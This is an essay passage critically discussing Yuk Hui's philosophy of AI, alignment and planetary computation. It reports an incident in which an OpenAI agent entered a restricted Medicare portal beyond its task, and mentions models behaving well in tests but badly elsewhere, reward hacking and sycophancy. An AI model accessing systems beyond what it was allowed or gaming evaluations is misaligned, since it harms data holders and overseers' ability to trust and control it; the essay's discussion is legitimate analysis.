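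The reason cannot be merely that a machine's rules come from outside, since people also get their first rules from parents and teachers. What matters for Kant is whether they can examine a rule by reason and make it their own. Lee makes the point more strongly, arguing that a program could apply the categorical imperative, Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, but would be running a procedure whose authority came from somebody else. Lee recalls Kant's example of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. Making the mechanism more complicated or less predictable would not make it free, and neither would adding feedback, as long as the system corrects itself towards a goal that it has no power to authorise.

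Lee and Hui hold similar views here, although Lee criticizes the book for moving too quickly from complexity and recursivity to reflection and autonomy. Hui took a firmer position when he spoke to Ivkovic, at least about moral autonomy.

Neither of them resolves the difficulty that nobody could observe a machine, or even a person, passing the Kant test. Kant thought that human actions, as events in nature, have causes like everything else, and he placed freedom beyond anything that people can observe. He also admitted that nobody can be certain that even one human action came purely from duty. Hui's test explains what he means by a moral being, but researchers cannot run it in a laboratory.

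A laboratory may not need to make a machine moral in order to align it. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. Kant gives him no moral credit for acting out of self-interest, but the child still pays a fair price. Developers who align a model want that sort of conduct, which doesn't require autonomy. However, the shopkeeper might cheat if no customer could find out, and a model could similarly behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Kant's distinction between motive and conduct is therefore a useful warning to alignment researchers about how their methods could fail, though it gives them no reason to stop.

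### An agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was carrying out a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

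Nothing in these reports suggests that the agent had given itself a law. In Kant's terms, it was as heteronomous as the turnspit. It still did something the Australian government did not want. Hui's claim that a machine follows rules set by others is therefore true in a sense, but not very reassuring, because developers can set the training and the task without foreseeing what the system will do. Hui's argument could also count in favour of alignment, because if a machine cannot judge its own conduct morally, people have more reason to shape that conduct beforehand.

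A few days before the news broke, Tang described the same sort of failure, saying that an AI that cares only about its exam score might break into the teacher's office and take the answers. Tang's remedy, which does not require the world to agree on one morality, is to tell AI during training what to pay attention to, make sure it understands that it lives within existing communities, and keep the checks on it open so that others can verify what it does.

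Lee agrees with Hui that alignment cannot be a neutral encoding of values that everyone shares, but he concludes that it is a political matter of who sets a system's objectives, how people negotiate the norms behind them, and whether anyone can hold the responsible institutions to account. He adds that appeals to national or cultural values treat divided communities as if they agreed, which is a fair warning for Hui's cosmotechnics. He also rejects the comparison of machines with slaves. A slave is a person with a will, which the master overrides by force. If Hui is right that a machine cannot be autonomous, it has no will to override, and the comparison hides the people who are in charge.

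The aftermath of the breach supports Lee. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described in a speech at the United Nations how the agent had hacked the system, and that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The breach may have affected three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described delays and worries in Canberra too. People were responsible for the twelve weeks of silence, and training the model better would not have shortened them.

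But politics does not cover the whole problem either. Even if a parliament, a company and the public agreed on exactly what an agent may do, engineers would still have to build one that kept to it, and the agent in the gym case shows that even a harmless request can go wrong. Hui and Lee have good arguments about whose norms a machine should follow, but they say little about how to make sure that it follows any.

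### Weapons, chatbots and the habit of judging

Hui's conclusion that people cannot outsource judgement is most convincing for weapons. If he is right about machines, an autonomous weapon that followed its rules of engagement perfectly would still not have judged that a particular person should die. The commander who sent it would have decided that in advance, without knowing who the person was. Better alignment would reduce mistakes but would not remove this objection. Adding a human operator would not necessarily remove it either, since someone who approves a target every few seconds is hardly judging.

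The chatbots are a poorer example. Researchers call a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear "sycophancy" and regard it as a failure of alignment. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan pleases the user without helping. That is a reason to align it better, although Hui could answer that even with an honest chatbot, the user still has to decide what to do with the advice.

Roome takes this worry further than Hui does. In his *Book Review*, he writes that the immediate danger is an overburdened person who hands difficult moral decisions to a fluent system. Ministers, chaplains and teachers who do this might appear ethically compliant without ever developing convictions tested by experience. Roome admires *Kant Machine* and thinks the alignment literature needs its central claim, that alignment cannot substitute for autonomous moral judgement. But he objects that the book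 places morality almost entirely inside one rational mind. People learn moral judgement slowly, in the company of others and under the pressure of real situations, and Hui offers few resources for protecting those habits.

This gap is surprising because Hui's ideas elsewhere could help fill it. His concept of cosmotechnics connects the moral order to shared practices such as medicine, and he told Schwabsky that an early education of sensibility is what shapes a person. A chaplain who learns from years of visiting the sick fits that account much better than Kant's lone reasoner. If Hui brought the two ideas together, he could explain what people lose when they let a chatbot decide for them, even when its answer is right.

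### What Hui does fear

Hui takes the dangers of AI seriously. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary, he told Ivkovic about a 1914 address in which the French philosopher Henri Bergson said that the Germany of the poets had given way to a Germany of machines. Bergson argued that the country's inner maturity had not kept up with its technical growth, and that the result was war. He warned against this hubris, and Hui sees it again in 2017, when Silicon Valley and China both accelerated their AI ambitions and Vladimir Putin said that whoever controls AI will control the world.

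The comparison is weak as history. Bergson was speaking about a country at war with his own, and France and Britain had plenty of machines too. That he found immaturity only in the enemy is a reason for caution about his theory. Hui improves on it by applying the diagnosis to both sides of the present rivalry, but he doesn't say how to measure a society's maturity or how much would be enough.

The fear doesn't depend on the Bergson comparison. Governments can start a war using AI that does exactly what they tell it, and no progress in alignment would prevent that. Hui is right that people who worry only about a robot revolt overlook this danger. The Bergson comparison doesn't cover the other danger, a system that does what nobody wanted. The Medicare breach is a small example of that. The two dangers can also make each other worse, since a government that is afraid of losing a race has a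 reason to use agents before anyone knows how to control them.

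## Planetary computation, technology companies and regulation

"We are living in a gigantic technological system," Hui said in his 2024 interview for CCCB Lab. He was echoing Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist who argued in the 1970s that separate techniques had grown together into one environment. When someone orders noodles by phone, for example, satellites locate the phone, a payment network moves the money, a program in a data centre chooses a rider, and another program sets the route the rider follows. Hui adds that machines now regulate themselves, so the system and the people in it adjust to each other.

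Planetary computation means networks, data centres, platforms and AI considered as one technical system that spans the Earth. In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui (2020) calls the process behind it planetarization, the mobilisation of all matter and energy. He says power now lies in infrastructure and no longer in parliament, and gives the example of euro banknotes, which show infrastructure where older notes had portraits. This is weak evidence, because the designer drew imaginary bridges to avoid favouring any country's heroes. Hui's better point is that infrastructure contains assumptions about what matters and what counts as knowledge, which its users may not notice.

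Planetary thinking is Hui's name for a politics that starts from this shared condition and looks beyond the nation-state without imposing one model. It aims at the biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity described in his 2023 proposals, and he holds that the first two depend on technodiversity. He wants people to create diversity as well as preserve it. He finds multiculturalism inadequate because it treats culture as cuisine and custom and overlooks technology, which can be uniform even where cuisines and customs differ.

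### Bratton's kinder view of the same system

Benjamin Bratton, an American design theorist, describes much the same system as Hui but views it more favorably. In his 2016 book *The Stack*, he called planetary-scale computation an accidental megastructure that crosses state borders and has six layers: Earth, cloud, city, address, interface and user. Bratton has since argued that people know climate change as a planetary fact only because of satellites, sensors and computer simulations, and that governing the planet will require more of this technology.

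Hui doesn't want to dismantle planetary computation either. He writes that thinking has to overcome planetarization and cannot simply negate it. But Bratton sees planetary computation as a tool for knowing the planet, while Hui sees it as one way of knowing that has spread everywhere and is taken to be the only one.

Bratton has the better case on climate. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, and countries that disagreed about how to measure it could hardly agree to cut it. But shared measurements don't determine how people should farm or build, so people could still respond with different technologies. That would give Bratton and Hui each part of what he wants. Somebody would have to decide which parts of the system should be common and which local, and Hui offers no rule for this.

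### Riders, shareholders and rules

Hui discussed technology companies in a May 2026 interview with El País. According to ovr.news, he regards them as primarily financial entities, which shape economies and increasingly dictate the terms of work. This would explain why a company might reject a gentler algorithm that works perfectly well, since shareholders will consider it worse if it earns less.

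Hui's example is food delivery, where the time allowed for an order within three kilometres shrinks every year as algorithms manage the riders' routes and performance. The Chinese magazine Renwu reported in 2020 that the limit for such a trip had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018, and that riders ran red lights to keep up. Hui wrote the same year that the industry uses human flesh to make up for the imperfections of algorithms. A rider risks a traffic accident to avoid a penalty in the data, and suffers more when his bicycle is damaged than when his body is. The rider still pedals but has little say in how to do the job.

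HumanXAI's *Yuk Hui and the Architecture of Algorithmic Control* (2026) reports from the same interview that Hui thinks regulation alone is not enough, and that he wants different technologies rooted in local communities and non-Western traditions. On this view, the debate over regulation is too narrow because both sides start from existing platforms and argue about how much freedom to give their owners.

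The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, is a good test of this. It forbids platforms from dismissing workers by algorithm alone and makes it easier for riders to claim employee status. That changes more than Hui's argument suggests, because a company that pays by the hour bears the cost of a slow kitchen or a flat tyre, which it could otherwise leave to the rider. But the app would still treat the city as a set of points and count a meal as late after a fixed number of minutes.

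Rules have also changed technologies themselves. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers had to redesign the refrigerator's cooling system. Hui could answer that it was still a refrigerator, but by that standard almost any successful law would fail to change technology's direction, including laws that save many lives.

### The prophecy of replacement

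In his 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Hui writes that people live within the industry's "self-fulfilling prophecy of replacement". The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that makes itself come true, such as a rumour that ruins a sound bank. In the case of work, an executive might announce that a profession is finished. Students would then avoid it, employers would stop hiring beginners, and investors would fund the promised machine, so that after a few years the profession really would be in trouble.

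Hui objects partly because these announcements leave the structure of society unchanged. He notes that neither capitalist nor so-called communist countries have turned talk of replacement into talk of liberation from work. This also answers a reader of the CCCB Lab article who commented that central planning homogenises technology as much as capitalism does, since Hui had already blamed both.

Some prophecies fail even when people make them forcefully. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Other prophecies are simply forecasts that come true because the machine works. Hui doesn't say how to tell the two kinds apart, though the difference matters to a student choosing a degree.

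### What a university is for

In his March 2026 essay on students and universities, Hui mentions advice from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that nobody needs to learn to code any more because AI lets anyone program, and that physics is the better choice. Hui takes this as one sign of a wider view that universities should rebuild themselves around AI. Another view is that universities can drop the humanities because they add nothing to the economy and hinder acceleration. Hui concedes that neither view is entirely wrong and that technology will change the university in any case. But he objects that both leave out the university's main function, which is to be a place where people argue about knowledge and about reason itself.

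Hui builds the argument on Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). In Kant's day, the "higher" faculties of theology, law and medicine trained people to serve the state, while the "lower" faculty of philosophy answered only to reason. Kant joked that the public wanted magicians from the higher faculties, who could give them a last-minute ticket to heaven after a wicked life, a win in court after they broke the law, and continued health after they abused their bodies. In Hui's updated list, people want to skip class and graduate with honours, live forever without exercise, and have an AI agent take care of every legal problem.

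The comparison works well for advertising but less well for the university's own position, because Kant was mainly defending philosophy against a censor. King Frederick William II had reprimanded him in 1794 for his writing on religion, and Kant waited until the king was dead to publish his defence. A government can stop censoring philosophers without spending anything, but a university whose students and donors all want AI degrees needs somebody to keep paying its philosophers.

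Hui calls for a new political economy that would redirect generative AI to higher ends. He describes those ends through Aristotle's idea of human flourishing and the "capabilities" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which are the things a person is really free to do and be. He calls AI artificial stupidity where companies use it mainly to predict, market to and watch their users. Capabilities are a more useful standard than most of his others because one can check them, for example by finding out whether a rider with a new app has time to eat lunch.

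### The Silicon Valley right

In the same essay, Hui criticises Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, two founders of the data company Palantir. He reads them as arguing that the West has lost its faith and can recover it only by developing technology that serves the nation. In Hui's view, this reduces progress to domination, whereas for Kant progress could only be moral.

Hui had been following Thiel's circle for years. *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (Hui, 2017) examines a movement that rejects democracy and equality as Enlightenment mistakes. Its main writers were Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wants to run the state like a business, and the British philosopher Nick Land. Hui explains them using Hegel's idea of the unhappy consciousness, which recognises a contradiction but cannot get beyond it. For the neoreactionaries, the contradiction is that the West spread its markets and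 machines across the world and then found that others could use them to overtake it.

According to Hui, the neoreactionaries want to escape from politics altogether. Land admired Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore as places that had given up politics for productivity, and he looked forward to an intelligence explosion that would make human quarrels irrelevant. Hui replies that Land was projecting a wish onto these cities from outside. He objects to surrendering to a destiny fixed by technology, though he doesn't reject the possibility of a superintelligence.

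In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025), Hui describes Vice President J. D. Vance as an ally of the neoreactionary movement in the White House. He argues that faith in open markets had run its course. He calls this faith thermodynamic ideology because it borrows the idea of an open system from physics. From this standpoint, he writes, Donald Trump's victory "could only be expected". But Trump won the popular vote by about one and a half percentage points, which is weak evidence that his victory was historically necessary. In his 2020 essay, Hui warned that Hegel's dialectic only reconstructs the past, and that people who project it forward end up like Francis Fukuyama.

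The 2017 essay's description of Urbit causes more trouble for Hui's own theory. Yarvin's company built Urbit as a network of personal servers, meant to replace users' dependence on a company's central machines. Hui describes this difference but draws no conclusion from it. Urbit starts from different assumptions about people and ownership than Facebook does, so it seems to add to technodiversity, even though Yarvin wants to abolish democracy. Diversity therefore cannot be Hui's only criterion for technology, and he needs the moral half of cosmotechnics to judge which differences are welcome.

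### Do open-weight models count?

Many governments hope to escape dependence on American companies by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France are well-known suppliers. It is hard to judge whether their models add to technodiversity, because they offer a real alternative in one sense but continue the same kind of technology in another.

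In the 2025 essay, Hui cites DeepSeek as evidence that the contest between states has become a war over technology, but he does not discuss its open weights. Later in the essay, he writes that East and West are developing "the same plan, the same technology, and the same philosophy of history", and he asks how anyone can be sure that a supposed pluralism is not a disguised monism.

Hui judges social networks by whether their underlying assumptions differ. Applying the same test here suggests fairly clearly, though this is an inference, that DeepSeek, Mistral and the American companies all supply one technology. DeepSeek's engineers invented a more efficient way for a model to store what it has already read. But their models, like the others, learn to predict the next token from enormous amounts of text, improve through further training on scored answers, and serve as general-purpose assistants.

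China also requires public chatbots to respect "core socialist values", so a Chinese model may refuse questions that an American one answers. This does little to address Hui's concern, because adding local values to an imported design resembles the Qing dynasty's formula of Chinese substance and western function, which he considers a mistake. Hui made a similar point in 2017 about China's Great Firewall, which filters the country's internet, observing that it could be built only thanks to Silicon Valley.

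Openness itself might still matter, because publishing a model's weights expresses a view about who should control knowledge and allows people far from the laboratory to give the model another purpose. e-flux's *Issue 151*, which carried Hui's 2025 essay, also included a proposal by Mikael Brunila to break up and decentralise AI with open models, new cryptography and federated learning, in which participants train a shared model while keeping their own data. Brunila's proposal is much more definite than anything Hui suggests. It would change who holds the data and who can watch whom, but a model trained this way may still rest on the same idea of knowledge.

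Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, comes closer to what Hui seems to want. In 2018 it asked speakers of the Māori language to record sentences, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and trained software to transcribe the language. It treats the recordings under *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship, and lets others use them only in ways that benefit Māori. The project used open-source software from Mozilla, an American organisation. If Hui demands a new architecture, this project fails too, as does nearly everything else anyone has built. It passes if he requires only a different purpose and a different relation to the community, but then an American open-weight model used on those terms could pass as well. Hui should say which he means, because that determines whether a community can start with existing software or must first develop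 a new architecture.

### The peace machine

In *Kant Machine*, Hui extends the argument to relations between states. His "peace machine" is a recursive political process in which people repeatedly revise their arrangements. He contrasts it with the idea of a superintelligence that would calculate peace and impose it from above. That idea is the same escape from politics he had found in the neoreactionaries.

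The model is Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant proposed a federation of free states that would grow as more of them joined, and he feared that a single world state would become a "soulless despotism". He also thought that differences of language and religion served peace in the long run by preventing one power from absorbing all the others. Someone who wants many technologies can find support in that argument. A computed peace would also have the defect Hui sees in machine morality, because the peoples living under it would be following a law they had not given themselves.

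But an arms race is recursive too, because each side responds to the other's last move and so changes what comes next. Recursion alone doesn't lead to peace, which also depends on what goal the participants adjust towards and whether they can trust one another's reports. Kant tried to meet these conditions with specific articles, including a ban on peace treaties that secretly reserve the grounds for a future war.

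Hui suggests "epistemological diplomacy" as a possible first step. He expects scholars and other producers of knowledge to begin it, because he sees diplomats as bound to the national interest and increasingly victims of social media. The Pugwash conferences are a precedent. From 1957 onwards, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there to discuss nuclear weapons. Their discussions helped contribute to arms-control treaties, but governments had to sign them. In *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, a reviewer for *Theory, Culture & Society* asks how planetary thinking could be possible given the "iron-grip" of nation-states on politics. Hui himself, in a 2025 essay, calls it an illusion that imperial powers will come to the table, listen and work out their differences.

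### Who builds the alternatives, and who pays

Hui can be criticized for naming few working alternatives and no way to pay for them. He points to local communities and to social networks that would begin with groups. He has given some thought to the design of such networks. In 2013, he and the computer scientist Harry Halpin published an essay proposing one in which people take part through groups and shared projects. But he hasn't explained how it would attract people whose friends are all on other networks.

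Regulation could help with that. The European Union's Digital Markets Act obliges WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that request it, so a small service no longer has to win over everybody's friends at once. Hui treats regulation as falling short of an alternative, but in this market an alternative may have little chance without it. An alternative may also have little chance without money. New Zealand's government granted Te Hiku Media's language project NZ$13 million over seven years, which is a large sum for a local broadcaster but a tiny one for a leading AI laboratory. A community can find enough money for its own speech recognition but not for its own frontier model, for which it would have to rely on a state or a company with plans of its own.

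Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar, thinks the demand for a programme overlooks what is valuable in Hui. In a 2021 essay for The New Atlantis, he described a "standard critique of technology" shared by Ellul, Ivan Illich, Neil Postman and others. He considers it largely correct but says it has done almost nothing to loosen technology's hold. In his account, these critics explain what is wrong with the system but give people little to live by. Hui's cosmotechnics interested him because it connects tools to a picture of the world and a way of life. He went on to look for such a way of life in Daoism, with its restraint and distrust of forcing things.

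This is a fair defence of Hui as a moral thinker. People change how they use tools when they come to want something else, and no regulation can make them want it. The defence works best for people who have some choice, such as a professor who decides to leave the phone at home. The delivery rider can't do that, because he receives his orders through the phone and is timed by it.
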